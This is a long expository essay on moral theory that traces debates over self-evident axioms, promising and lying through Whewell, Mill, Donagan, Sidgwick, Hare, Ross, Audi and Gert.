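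If morality is similar, a moral truth can be necessary even though most people have missed it. Their laws and customs already contain the idea in a rough form, and moralists gradually make it clear. *Whewell on the Principle of Purity* (2014) lists the ideas that organise his system, each with an axiom:

| Idea | Axiom |
|---|---|
| Benevolence | Love every human being as a human being |
| Justice | Let each person have what is his own |
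| Truth | Keep to the understanding between people that language implies |
| Purity | Let the higher parts of human nature govern the lower |
| Order | Obey the laws of your society, as a necessary condition of morality |

The rule against lying follows from the axiom of truth. People who speak to each other share an understanding that they mean what they say, and a liar breaks it. But Whewell thought that axioms alone could not produce a complete code. "Let each person have what is his own" cannot be applied until a law of property determines who owns what. Similarly, the axiom of truth does not by itself determine whether the understanding between speakers extends to a man with a sword.

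Whewell thought an important difference between ethics and physics is that a physicist has to change a law that doesn't fit the facts, while a moralist asks people to change conduct that doesn't fit a moral law. This is sensible as a view of conduct, but it leaves the moralist without anything like a failed experiment to show that he has the law wrong.

### Mill's attack

John Stuart Mill made this his main complaint in an 1852 essay on Whewell's moral philosophy. He argued that an appeal to inner conviction turns whatever people already believe into self-evident truth, and so gives existing opinion unearned protection from criticism. An external standard, such as happiness, at least lets someone show that an accepted practice does harm.

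Mill's best example was animals. Whewell had thought it absurd of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, to count the pleasures of animals alongside those of humans. *Whewell on Benevolence* (2016) explains that Whewell based benevolence on sympathy with common humanity, which gives animals no equal place. Mill was willing to stake the whole dispute on this point. He compared the refusal to count an animal's pain with a slaveholder's refusal to count a slave's, and said that each seems natural to the people who benefit from it.

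The axiom of purity is open to the same charge. Whewell wrote that a man in love, looking forward to marriage, sees "as a self-evident truth" that desire needs affection to purify it. Many people would now see this as the opinion of a Victorian clergyman rather than a self-evident truth. Mill had also made a more general objection to Whewell's philosophy of science. Whewell admitted that scientists come to find inconceivable what earlier generations firmly believed. Mill argued that if one generation can find self-evident what another found false, the feeling of self-evidence does not prove that a belief is true.

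Whewell can reply that he never treated the feeling as proof. People have to clarify an idea before they can rely on it, and clarifying it may lead them to condemn the customs in which they first found it. Roman law treated slaves as property, and many respectable people accepted this. Someone who takes seriously the axiom that human beings are to be loved as human beings must conclude that the law was unjust. This criticism comes from inside a tradition and doesn't need Mill's external standard. Mill also needs convictions, since he has to start from some belief about what is good. Sidgwick later argued that utilitarianism needs a self-evident axiom.

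The reply answers the charge that Whewell's method could never criticise received opinion, but it doesn't explain how to recognise a successful clarification. If one moralist says that clarifying benevolence extends it to animals, and another says that this replaces it with a different idea, Whewell has no agreed way to settle the dispute. His axioms about justice and order add to the difficulty because both draw much of their content from existing law. Mill was right that received opinion enters the system near the top, though wrong to suppose that it must stay there unchanged.

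### Donagan's principle of respect

In *The Theory of Morality* (1977), Donagan attempted a stricter deduction. He took the part of the Hebrew and Christian moral tradition that doesn't depend on belief in God and proposed to derive all of it from one principle, that it is never permissible "not to respect every human being, oneself or any other, as a rational creature".

The principle doesn't specify which acts fail to respect someone, so Donagan adds what he calls specificatory premises. Each identifies a kind of act that fails to respect someone in certain circumstances. These premises and the principle together yield first-order precepts about which kinds of act are permissible. He separates these from second-order precepts, which concern intentions and blame. A doctor who gives the wrong drug through an innocent mistake may do something impermissible without being at fault.

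Langan, in *Recent Philosophical Work in Moral Theory*, reports that Donagan builds exceptions into the precepts themselves, such as an exception for self-defence in the precept on killing. But Donagan includes no clause that would lift a prohibition if the consequences of keeping it were drastic enough.

The notes *Donagan, Alan* (2010) go through the moral rules Donagan deduces. People may not kill themselves at will, though he allows suicide for someone whose illness makes him a danger to others, or who cannot otherwise escape dehumanising conditions. People must develop their abilities according to some coherent plan of life, but they may choose whether to become a soldier or a professor. No one may enslave another person. People must promote others' well-being when they can do so by permissible means and without disproportionate inconvenience. Donagan resolves most apparent conflicts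 of duty by the restriction to permissible means, since it ensures that the duty to help never requires a forbidden act.

Donagan, a Kantian, treats promises more leniently than Kant's reputation would suggest. He thinks breaking a contract is wrong for much the same reason as lying, but he permits it when a more pressing duty arises. Someone who has promised a kidnapper a ransom to free a hostage, for example, need not pay it. In such cases Donagan appeals to tacit conditions that everyone who understands promising takes a promise to contain.

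### A derivation in full

His precept against force shows how the system works. Put in steps, the argument runs:

1. It is impermissible not to respect every human being as a rational creature.
2. To respect a normal adult as a rational creature, you must treat him as responsible for the conduct of his own affairs.
3. Someone who interferes by force with a normal adult's conduct of his life, without a special adequate reason, does not treat him as responsible for his own affairs.
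4. Therefore, someone who interferes in this way does not respect him as a rational creature (from 2 and 3).
5. Therefore, it is impermissible to interfere by force with a normal adult's conduct of his life without a special adequate reason (from 1 and 4).

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first three lines must accept the last. The premises also explain why it is wrong to lock up a competent adult for his own good, even if it would make him healthier, and why children, whom the second premise doesn't mention, need separate treatment.

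Donagan does not claim to have proved the first line. According to Langan, he thought that rational considerations support it but was not confident that anyone could demonstrate it. His colleague Alan Gewirth attempted a demonstration in *Reason and Morality* (1978), arguing that anyone who acts must value the freedom and well-being that action requires, and must therefore claim a right to them. Because his only ground for the claim is that he is an agent, he must grant the same right to every other agent. Critics usually attack the move from needing something to having a right to it. A castaway needs water, but his need alone doesn't mean that anyone has wronged him if he goes without.

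### Where do the specificatory premises come from?

Even if we grant the first line, the third is a problem because it leaves unclear what counts as a "special adequate reason". Stopping a man from stabbing a stranger counts and stopping him from eating too much cake doesn't, but we can hardly infer this from the word "respect". Donagan seems to have consulted his judgements about which uses of force are acceptable in such cases and written the premise to match. If so, the deduction only restates those judgements.

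Wertheimer's (1983) review of Donagan's *The Theory of Morality*, which shares the book's title, develops the objection by asking what Donagan means by respect. If respecting people is a way of behaving, it amounts to respecting their rights, so we need to know what those rights are before we can apply the principle. If respect is an attitude, no particular action follows from it, because how people act on an attitude depends on everything else they believe and want. Donagan himself describes Shakespeare's Falstaff as keeping his respect for others through frequent misconduct, which ought to be impossible on a strict reading of the system.

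Wertheimer also quotes Rawls, who denied that respect for persons could serve as a basis for principles of justice, because one needs the principles to say what respect requires. The disagreement between Rawls and Robert Nozick supports this point. Both appeal to respect, but they defend radically different rights, and Nozick argues that Rawls's theory violates the principle they share. Tomlinson similarly finds Donagan's principle too vague to support clear deductions.

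The deduction of the duty to help others is especially doubtful. Donagan derives it from the premise that someone who respects other people will take satisfaction in their well-being and further it as far as he prudently can. Wertheimer thinks this describes love or sympathy rather than respect. We also rescue drowning puppies, and not because we respect them as rational creatures.

Donagan's best reply begins with his claim that the relevant notion of respect cannot usefully be defined, but that people who share the life of a culture shaped by the tradition largely agree about what it covers. He says they can use that agreement to establish many specificatory premises with virtual certainty. They learn the concept from examples, as they learn "cruel" or "insulting", but can then apply it to new cases without first deciding what is right. For instance, you can tell that reading a friend's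 diary treats her with disrespect before you have settled whether, all things considered, you may read it. The judgement about respect is therefore a real premise, because it doesn't already assume the verdict.

He could add that people can discover a principle after the cases it explains. Mathematicians accepted most of arithmetic long before anyone wrote down axioms for it, and they chose the axioms partly because these gave the right theorems, but the theorems still follow from the axioms. In ethics too, a principle that people first reached by thinking about cases might still be what makes the actions in those cases right or wrong.

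This is a good defence of some of his premises. His precept on lying rests on the premise that a liar deprives his hearer of the chance to judge on the best evidence available, and you can check that before you decide whether the lie was wrong. You can't do the same with "without a special adequate reason", because nobody can tell whether a reason for using force is adequate except by deciding whether it justifies the force. The precept is still true, but only because "adequate" already means "enough to justify the force", just as Aquinas's ban on "undue" killing is true because "undue" already means "wrong".

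Slavery is the best evidence that the principle can correct inherited moral judgements as well as repeat them. Donagan counts the prohibition of slavery as fundamental to the tradition, though Jews and Christians tolerated the practice for centuries. If he is right, they already held a principle that ruled out slavery, and deducing this consequence corrected their judgement. Wertheimer doubts that they held it. He argues that nobody before the end of the eighteenth century said that we should respect every person, and that early Christianity taught love, which is compatible with controlling people for their own good. On his account, modern liberals adopted a new principle and then read it back into old texts. The principle could still be true, but the agreement on which Donagan's premises rest would be more recent and more local than he supposed.

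Donagan's precepts are deducible only in a weaker sense than he intended. They follow from his premises, so anyone who rejects a precept has to say which premise is false. Most lists of duties lack this advantage. But the conclusions can be no more certain than the premises, and people support many of the premises with the same judgements about cases that the system was meant to justify.

Kant and Donagan both begin with respect for rational beings, but they reach different conclusions about lying to the murderer because their rules cover different statements. Kant's rule of 1797 covers statements that the speaker cannot avoid making, so it forbids the lie. Donagan's precept covers only free communication between responsible people. A man who must answer at the point of a sword is not communicating freely, so the precept does not forbid his lie. The word "respect" does not by itself determine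 which statements either rule covers.

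## Sidgwick and the utilitarians on axioms and everyday rules

Donagan could keep his precept against force true because the word "adequate" left open what the precept forbade. Henry Sidgwick, who taught at Cambridge a generation after Whewell, thought most everyday moral rules survive in the same way. People agree that promises ought to be kept as long as nobody asks which promises. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick (1907) goes through common-sense morality rule by rule, looking for axioms. He finds a few very abstract ones, which do not include "keep your promises" or "do not lie".

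### Four tests for an axiom

Sidgwick agreed with Whewell that moral reasoning must start from something people know without proof, but he was stricter about what could count. He required an axiom to have clear and precise terms, to seem self-evident after careful reflection, to be consistent with every other axiom, and to be undisputed among competent judges.

Sidgwick insists on reflection because people easily mistake strong feelings and familiar opinions for intuitions. He compares this to etiquette, where a well-brought-up person sees at a glance what is polite and wants no further reason for doing it, even though custom alone makes it polite. We usually find some rules in other people's moral codes that seem just as conventional, so we should expect to have a few of our own.

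The test of agreement rests on the thought that if you deny something I find evident, one of us is wrong. If I have no more reason to suspect your mind than mine, I can't remain certain. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, points out that agreement doesn't add support on this view. The tests remove errors, and a principle that passes them is justified by being evident.

### What happens to promises

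Promising was the everyday rule most likely to pass, and Sidgwick treats it generously. He allows that it may need a definition. Most people couldn't define a circle as a line whose every point is equally far from the centre, but they recognise the definition when they hear it. He thinks they would recognise three qualifications to the rule in the same way. A promise binds in the sense in which both parties understood it, the person who received it can release you, and it can't cancel a duty you already had. Without the last, you could escape any duty by promising someone not to do it.

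People soon stop agreeing. Suppose you promise to buy a neighbour's boat after he lies about the engine. If you would never have promised without the lie, most people will think you are free. The case is less clear if the engine was only one of five things you liked about the boat, or if he told no lie and simply kept quiet about the rot. Sidgwick notes that the law often lets a seller keep quiet about defects, and that this doesn't settle whether the buyer is morally bound. Promises obtained partly by threats raise the same difficulty, because pressure, like deception, comes in degrees.

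It is also hard to say whether a promise still binds you when circumstances have changed. If keeping it would now have quite different effects from those you both expected, your neighbour ought to release you, but he may refuse. Some people say you are then still bound. Others, like Aquinas, say that a promise holds only while conditions stay the same, but then somebody has to decide which changes matter. If the neighbour has died, he can't release you. Most people would then try to do what he would have wanted, though Sidgwick observes that it is hard to infer this from what he wanted when things were different.

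Keeping a promise can also turn out to be bad for the person you made it to. Nobody thinks you should give a man what you know to be poison because you promised it to him and he insists that it is wholesome food. But if the harm is smaller and he understands his own affairs about as well as you do, at some point you ought to defer to his judgement. Common sense doesn't determine where that point is, or how much you must sacrifice to keep a foolish promise.

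Sidgwick finds a clear consensus only about promises that meet all these conditions. Almost everyone accepts the short rule, "keep your promises", but it isn't precise. A precise rule would have to cover the boat, the dead neighbour and the foolish promise, and conscientious people would disagree about it. It would also have so many clauses that nobody could claim to see its truth just by understanding it. The rule therefore fails either the test of clarity or the tests of reflection and agreement, depending on how you state it.

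Sidgwick also thinks, on reflection, that breaking a promise is wrong because it disappoints someone who relied on you. He therefore finds it hard to believe that you should keep a promise when keeping it would do much more harm than the disappointment would. If merely saying "I will" created the duty, it might well be absolute.

Sidgwick notes that people disagree about what truth-telling requires, and whether they owe each other true statements or true beliefs. The householder who tells the murderer "I saw him in the street an hour ago" may be speaking truly but means to mislead. Common sense also allows, if reluctantly, untruths to children, invalids and robbers, and to people who ask what they have no right to know when a refusal to answer would give the secret away. An old argument holds that lying would defeat itself if everyone felt free to lie. Sidgwick finds this forceful but not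 decisive. In special circumstances it might be good if people stopped believing a certain kind of statement. Little would be lost, for instance, if murderers could no longer trust the answers to their questions. We also often have reason to expect that others won't copy us.

Sidgwick still thought these rules adequate for ordinary life. It is less clear whether he thought people know them to be true, and Skorupski (2001), in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, finds the text hard to interpret. Skorupski makes a good point about gratitude, which is that I can know I owe some thanks to someone who helped me out of sheer goodwill, even if I can't say how much. If knowledge can be imprecise in this way, the failure of everyday rules to qualify as axioms doesn't show that they depend on some deeper principle.

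### From the axioms to utilitarianism

Sidgwick thinks three principles do pass. According to his axiom of justice, if an act is right for me and wrong for you, some difference between our natures or circumstances must explain it, beyond the fact that we are two people. This corrects the Golden Rule, which as it stands would let a man help with someone else's sin because he would like help with his own. The axiom requires a reason for treating others in a way you would resent, but doesn't specify which reasons are good.

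The axiom of prudence concerns time. You may prefer a pleasure today to a greater one in ten years because the later one is less certain, but not merely because it is later. The axiom of benevolence extends the same impartiality to people, and it leads to utilitarianism as follows:

1. From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's.
2. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, not merely at one part of it.
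3. So each of us ought to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller or we are less able to know or secure it (from 1 and 2).
4. Happiness, meaning a surplus of pleasure over pain, is the only thing ultimately good.
5. So each of us ought to aim at the greatest happiness of all (from 3 and 4).

The exception in the third line allows for much of common-sense morality. Parents usually know what their children need and are well placed to provide it, so a world in which they attend mainly to their own children may contain more good than one in which everybody tries to look after everybody. The axiom supports a rule of loyalty to family, but only as far as the rule does good.

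However, prudence seemed to Sidgwick to support egoism, the rival theory that each person ought to pursue his own greatest happiness. Suppose an act would reduce your happiness by ten units and increase a stranger's by twelve. Benevolence requires the act, but egoism forbids it. Sidgwick found both principles reasonable and could not subordinate either to the other, a problem he called the dualism of the practical reason. If a God rewarded virtue after death, the same acts would satisfy both principles. But Sidgwick didn't think ethics could establish that such a God exists, and he ended the first edition of his book with the word "failure".

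The conflict is hard to state. Skorupski points out that if the principle of prudence is only that your own good gives you a reason to act, it is compatible with the claim that other people's good does too. If each principle is meant to identify the only kind of reason there is, they contradict each other whether or not God rewards virtue. Sidgwick needed a reading between these two, and Skorupski doubts that he found one. The stronger reading is awkward for Sidgwick because he had told Whewell's followers that when two intuitions conflict, at least one of them must contain an error.

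### Rules for people who are not angels

A utilitarian who accepts the fifth line still has to decide how to live from day to day. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill answered critics who said that nobody has time to calculate how each act affects general happiness. He pointed out that sailors go to sea with a nautical almanac that has already been calculated, and that people have likewise had all of human history to learn how murder, theft and lying affect happiness. Mill called the rules based on these lessons secondary principles. He thought people need to appeal directly to the first principle only when secondary principles conflict. He accepted that the rule against lying has exceptions, such as denying information to a criminal when nothing else will prevent a great and undeserved evil, but he wanted people to recognise the exceptions in advance and keep them narrow.

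The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare developed this into a two-level theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge, perfect impartiality and ample time, who could work out the best act in every case, and, at the other extreme, someone who can only follow rules he has learned. Real people are somewhere between the two. When they have the leisure to think critically, they should choose the rules that do the most good for people with ordinary weaknesses. The rest of the time they should follow those rules and feel strongly about them.

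A simple calculation shows why the rules should be strict. Suppose a man is tempted to lie on a hundred occasions, and lying would be best on two of them. If he judges each case as it comes, he will talk himself into more lies, say twenty. Even if those include the two good lies, he has told eighteen bad ones. If he never lies, he makes only two mistakes. The strict habit is better unless the two good lies matter more than the eighteen bad ones together.

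The last condition keeps the rule from being quite absolute. A lie that saves a life may well outweigh eighteen shabby ones, so Hare would want people to break the rule then, though with great reluctance. He also used the two levels to answer critics who invent cases in which a dreadful act produces the most happiness. He argued that we should expect a well-brought-up person to recoil from such an act, because we trained her for the world she lives in and not for the critic's example.

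Bernard Williams, one of Hare's persistent critics, doubted that anyone can hold a conviction firmly while regarding it as a useful device. Hare could reply that doctors who know exactly why hospitals have strict hygiene rules still follow them. But doctors can follow those rules without believing anything false, whereas Hare's well-trained person feels that a lie is wrong in itself and believes on reflection that it is wrong only because of what lying leads to. Sidgwick had already followed this line of thought to the uncomfortable conclusion that an act might be right if done in secret even though it would be wrong to recommend it openly, and that utilitarians should avoid publicizing this opinion.

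### Hurka's objection

Both Mill and Hare assume that everyday duties have no authority of their own. Sidgwick meant his review to establish this, but Hurka argues in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology* that it doesn't. Hurka thinks Sidgwick didn't clearly grasp the idea of a duty that can be outweighed, which Ross later called a prima facie duty. Sidgwick's examples of duties that don't derive from consequences tend to be absolute ones, such as doing justice "though the sky should fall".

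This affects the test of consistency first. In Ross's case of the promise and the accident, "keep your promises" and "help people in danger" would contradict each other if each settled what you should do, all things considered. But "the promise is a reason to go" and "the accident is a reason not to" can both be true, so the conflict doesn't prove that either principle is wrong.

Sidgwick also moves too quickly from the observation that consequences matter in common-sense morality to the conclusion that nothing else does. Suppose you have damaged a neighbour's fence and could either repair it or do a stranger a slightly larger favour. Most people think you should repair the fence, unless you could save the stranger's life instead. As Hurka says, this pattern fits a duty that can be outweighed. It doesn't fit utilitarianism, which implies that you should do the slightly larger favour.

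Sidgwick could still object that nobody can say exactly how much weight each duty has. But he admits that people can compare even their own pleasures only roughly, and he never counts this against utilitarianism. His questions about the boat are harder to answer, because they concern which promises are binding, not how much weight a binding promise has. Hurka concedes that someone who claims to see by intuition that promises bind ought to be able to say which ones do. He replies that the utilitarian principle is also unclear in some cases. Ten people with eight units of happiness each have eighty in total. Adding five people with four each raises the total to a hundred but lowers the average below seven. This is an improvement if "the greatest happiness" means the total but not if it means the average, and it is not self-evident which it means.

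Hurka then applies Sidgwick's method to Sidgwick's own axioms. "Other things equal, promote the good of others" is plausible and widely accepted, but it doesn't yield utilitarianism, since a promise or a right might make other things unequal. Utilitarianism follows from the stronger principle "Always do whatever produces the most good", which many people reject. Sidgwick cites Kant as agreeing with him about benevolence, but Kant never thought benevolence could justify a lie. Sidgwick also claims that a "plain man" would unhesitatingly deny that he may pursue his own happiness when this means sacrificing someone else's greater happiness. Hurka finds this hard to believe, especially if the greater good requires killing an innocent person.

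Hurka associates one possible defence with Skelton and Robert Shaver. Sidgwick could rely on the modest axiom alone if nothing else is self-evident, because then nothing could outweigh benevolence. Hurka answers that utilitarianism would no longer be certain, since it would depend on eleven chapters of argument against every other duty. A utilitarian can accept that loss of certainty, but the defence also works only if those arguments succeed, and against duties that can be outweighed they establish little more than that the duties have vague boundaries.

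### Trusting principles over cases

Utilitarians can also resist by asking why most people's judgements about fences and killing, on which Hurka relies, should carry any weight. Peter Singer, who interprets Sidgwick as resting his theory on self-evident principles and not on its fit with common opinion, has long made this objection. Nye argues for it carefully in *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods* (2015).

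Nye imagines a slaveholder whose judgements about cases all depend on race. Thinking about more cases won't help him, because the same prejudice will affect every judgement, and a principle chosen to fit those judgements will simply describe the prejudice. He does better to ask whether race could matter in itself, once he sees that it amounts to things like skin colour and where one's ancestors lived. The idea that it could is hard to believe when considered in general terms. Nye concludes that cases can suggest principles and help us understand them, but if a principle still seems true when we fully understand it, the fact that it conflicts with our judgement about a case is never by itself a reason to give it up.

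Nye applies this to Singer's best-known example. You pass a child drowning in a pond and could save her at the cost of a $200 pair of shoes. Nearly everyone thinks you must. The case shows the appeal of the principle that it is wrong not to prevent serious harm when you can do so with a trivial sacrifice, other things being equal. Yet most people also think it is permissible not to send $200 to aid organisations that could do even more good with it. Nye would keep the principle and give up the judgement about aid.

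Singer has also argued that our reactions to cases are suspect because evolution shaped them. Nye doesn't think this is a reason to trust principles instead, because evolution also shaped the minds that assess principles. The belief that pain gives you a reason to avoid something probably helped our ancestors survive, but that doesn't make it less credible.

General principles can also reflect prejudice, as Whewell's axiom of purity did. Nye acknowledges this through one of his characters, an English aristocrat who at first finds it plausible that beating someone matters less if the victim isn't a gentleman. Nye's remedy is to spell out what a principle means, with the help of cases, and see whether it still appeals. For example, someone might claim that you need never do more just because others fail to do their share. Suppose two children are drowning and another bystander walks away. You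 have saved one child, and saving the second would ruin your jacket. On Nye's account, the case both conflicts with the principle and shows how petty it is.

A critic of utilitarianism can say the same about killing one innocent person to bring slightly greater benefits to others. The case shows her what "always do whatever produces the most good" really means, and the principle loses its appeal. A utilitarian can't use Nye's method to rule out this response in advance. The method also doesn't favour principles of Sidgwick's kind over duties that can be outweighed. Nye thinks both Sidgwick and Ross used it, and several of the principles Nye finds most plausible, such as that harming someone is a reason against an act, include the clause "all else held equal".

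## Ross on duties that can be outweighed

Hurka used Ross's idea of prima facie duty against Sidgwick, but Ross himself was arguing mainly against G. E. Moore, who held that an act is right if it produces more good than any other act open to the agent. Ross objected that on this view your neighbours matter to you only as people you might benefit. They may also be your friends or children, or people you owe money or have made promises to, and Ross thought each of these relations gives you a reason of its own.

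### The list

Ross proposes seven kinds of prima facie duty, without claiming that the list is complete or final.

| Duty | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise you have made, openly or by implication |
| Reparation | A wrong you have done |
| Gratitude | Services other people have done for you |
| Justice | Happiness that people have out of proportion to their merit |
| Beneficence | Other people whose lives you can make better |
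| Self-improvement | Your own capacity for more virtue or knowledge |
| Non-maleficence | The harm you could do to others |

Ross then shortens his list to five basic duties. He thinks that virtue and knowledge are good whoever has them, and that it is also good for people to be happy in proportion to their merit. He therefore groups justice and self-improvement with beneficence under a general duty to produce as much good as possible.

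Ross compares these duties with forces. The earth pulls on a book even when a table holds it up, which is consistent with the law of gravitation because the law describes the pull, not the actual movement. Similarly, a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, but whether you ought to keep it depends on everything else that is true of the act. Ross thinks general moral principles can be absolute only if we distinguish them from verdicts about what to do, which are defeasible.

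### A promise and an accident

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at four to look at holiday photographs. On the way you come across a car crash where a woman is bleeding badly and nobody else has stopped. The duty to keep your promise counts against helping her, and the duty to relieve her distress counts in favour. Ross says you should study the situation until you reach a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing. This is easy here because the promise is trivial and the woman may die. The answer might change if an ambulance crew were already treating her, or if you had promised to drive your friend to hospital for an operation.

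Moore would also tell you to stop, because stopping does more good. To separate his explanation from Moore's, Ross supposes that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, with all other effects equal. On Moore's theory, you should break the promise. Ross thinks only a much greater difference would justify breaking it.

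A utilitarian can reply that the other effects are never equal, because every broken promise weakens people's trust in promises. Ross answers that we can include this in the sum. Suppose the effect on trust adds 20 units if you keep the promise and subtracts 30 if you break it. Keeping it now produces 1,020 units. If the other act would bring its beneficiary 1,051, breaking the promise produces 1,021 after the loss of trust, and the theory again requires you to break it for one extra unit. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it couldn't affect general confidence in promises, but he thinks the man is still bound.

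These arguments show that utilitarianism conflicts with what most people think about promises. A utilitarian who trusts principles over cases, as Singer does, would give up the common opinion. Ross reports that he has tried to do this and can't. He treats the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people as the data of ethics, and would reject one only if it conflicted with others that stood up better to reflection. Nye's slaveholder shows the risk in this method, because a prejudiced person's convictions may all support each other.

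After you have helped the woman, you still owe your friend amends, so you might apologise and arrange to see the photographs another day. Ross says you will feel compunction about breaking your promise, but not shame or repentance. Philosophers call what is left over moral residue, and it supports Ross's account. If the promise had mattered only as a means of producing good, and you produced more good by breaking it, it is hard to see why you would owe anything to your friend in particular. A utilitarian can say that making amends maintains trust, but that doesn't seem to be why your friend deserves an apology.

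The residue doesn't quite fit Ross's list as he first states it. There, reparation is owed for wrongful acts, and you did nothing wrong by stopping. Elsewhere he traces reparation to injuries inflicted on others, which fits better because a friend left waiting in the rain has lost something even if you acted rightly.

### Certain principles, uncertain verdicts

Ross thinks we learn moral principles from particular cases. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, finds the same with balls on a wire, and eventually sees that two and two must make four. Similarly, someone sees a reason to keep one promise, then another, and with enough maturity and attention finds it self-evident that there is a reason to keep any promise.

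Ross thinks our verdicts about particular acts are less secure, because a claim is certain only if it is self-evident or follows from self-evident premises, and these verdicts meet neither condition. Any act will probably help or harm people you know nothing about. Even if you knew all its effects, you would have no principle for weighing the considerations for and against it. Ross compares this to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others, though nobody calculates its overall beauty from a list of those respects. Geometry is easier, because an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever else is true of it.

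Ross sees no way to lay down general rules for ranking the duties. The simplest rankings fail on his own examples. If promises always came before helping, you would have to leave the woman bleeding, and if helping always came first, you would have to break a promise for one extra unit of good. How much each duty weighs depends on how serious the particular promise is and how great the particular need is. Ross does say that promises, reparation and gratitude carry a great deal of weight, and that the duty not to harm is more binding than the duty to help.

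*An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, a defence of Ross, points out that some of these comparisons don't require a ranking. If you kill one person to save another, the good and the harm roughly cancel out, so the separate duty not to harm decides the matter. In harder cases Ross falls back on Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross (1877—1971)*, Aristotle was writing about cases where it is unclear where the virtuous course lies between two extremes. Ross claims only that he can't see a complicated rule that would do better, which doesn't prove that there isn't one.

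### Is the list a heap?

Critics complain that Ross lists unconnected duties without explaining why these belong on the list and others don't. He replies that being faithful to what we think matters more than having a tidy system, and that Moore's followers drew up their list of goods by the same kind of reflection.

*An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* gives the better reply that Ross derives many everyday duties from a few basic ones. The duty to obey the law, for example, combines gratitude for what your country has given you, an implicit promise you make by living there, and the good that the laws do. Under a very bad government the laws no longer do that good, so the duty is weaker. The duty not to lie rests on both the harm that lies usually do and the implicit promise in conversation. A habitual liar has released other people from that promise, so lying to him is less serious. On this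 account, anyone who wants to add a basic duty must show that it doesn't derive from the others, and anyone who wants to remove one must show that it does. The paper compares Ross's five duties with the five axioms of Euclid's geometry, which people don't regard as an unconnected heap.

A critic may still ask what the five have in common. Robert Audi tried to answer in *The Good in the Right* (2004) by inferring something like Ross's duties from Kant's Formula of Humanity. Ross had sometimes written as if nobody could prove a self-evident principle, but Audi argues that you can know such a principle by understanding it and also infer it from something else. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Bertrand Russell had made the same point about simple truths of arithmetic, which remain evident even if logicians can deduce them.

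People seemed to need other moral judgements to say what Donagan's principle of respect required. In *Kantian Intuitionism as a Framework for the Justification of Moral Judgments* (2015), Audi tries to avoid this problem by explaining what it is to treat someone merely as a means without using moral terms. Roughly, you treat someone merely as a means if you use him for some purpose and are disposed not to care how the treatment affects him in any other way. An employer does this if he orders a timid worker to do a risky job, intending to leave him to struggle alone if it becomes very dangerous. Treating someone as an end mainly means doing something for that person's good, for its own sake.

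Audi thinks the formula also helps with conflicts between duties. Suppose you could get someone to do a very good thing for a third person by making him a promise you don't intend to keep. If you don't care what he will suffer when you break it, you are using him merely as a means, which is a further reason not to make the promise.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds "I should not lie" much clearer than the formula it is supposed to follow from, and says the formula almost seems to be an "empty shell". Audi's example of the employer answers part of this complaint, since we can recognise what is wrong with such callousness without consulting a list of duties.

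The formula explains less about your promise to look at the photographs. You aren't treating your friend merely as a means when you stop at the crash, because you care that he is waiting. But Ross thinks the promise still counts against stopping, and that it counts for more than the good that keeping it would do your friend. He argues that if you have promised someone a benefit worth 1,000 units, you may not replace it merely because a different one would bring the same person 1,001. Neither half of the formula, as Audi explains it, seems to account for this. Audi's own list has ten duties, including duties to preserve freedom and to treat people respectfully, so the Kantian principle gives Ross's duties a common theme but doesn't reduce their number.

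### Weighing without a rule

If no rule determines how much each duty weighs, the verdict can look arbitrary. Ross replies that his opponents face the same problem when they must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure. He adds that people who reflect are more likely to do their duty than people who act on a whim, just as they are more likely to look after their own interests, though they can't be certain of either. This is a fair answer for cases like the crash, where there are good reasons for the verdict. But if two careful people agree about all the facts and still weigh the duties differently, Ross offers no way to settle the disagreement except further reflection.

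Bernard Gert, an American philosopher, offered a procedure for such cases in *Common Morality* (2004). Stratton-Lake (2005), in *Common Morality*, his review of the book, sets out its ten rules. The first five forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, and depriving people of freedom or pleasure. The others are not to deceive, to keep your promises, not to cheat, to obey the law and to do your duty. Breaking these causes the same harms indirectly. Gert thinks you may break a rule if you have an adequate justification, which you test in two steps:

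1. Find out all the morally relevant facts, and use them to describe the kind of violation you are considering.
2. Estimate what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of violation was allowed, and what would happen if everyone knew that it was not. If the first outcome is better, the violation is justified.

If everyone knew that people may miss trivial appointments to help the badly injured, friends would sometimes wait in vain, but some lives would be saved, so you may stop at the crash. The procedure also gives a plausible answer about the two dying men. One broken promise between them wouldn't affect trust in general, but if everyone knew that such promises didn't bind, nobody in their position could take comfort from one. Gert can also reject the secret exceptions that Sidgwick reluctantly allowed, because the second step supposes that everyone knows about them.

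The procedure still requires judgement. You can describe what you do at the crash as "breaking a promise in order to help someone" or as "breaking a trivial promise to help someone who may die", but a general permission for the first would do far more damage. People also rank harms differently. Gert accepts that difficult cases have no single right answer, so fully informed, rational people may disagree about them. Ross thinks the right act is the one you would see to be your duty if you knew everything, though you can't be sure which act that is.

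Stratton-Lake prefers Ross's principles to Gert's rules in one respect. Gert's rules are commands, and you can always ask why you should obey a command. Ross's principles state reasons, so "because you promised" already explains why you should go. The two theories also differ about helping. Gert treats preventing harm as an ideal that morality encourages but doesn't require, so his rules permit you to stop at the crash but don't oblige you to. Stratton-Lake allows that this suits cases where helping is more than anyone could demand, but most of us think it wrong to refuse help when giving it would burden us little or not at all.

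### What would count against Ross

Ross claims that each of his basic duties always carries some weight, so a case where one carries no weight would be a counterexample. Harmless lies in a card game are not a counterexample, because Ross doesn't consider the duty not to lie basic. *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* explains that the players have cancelled their implicit promise to speak honestly.

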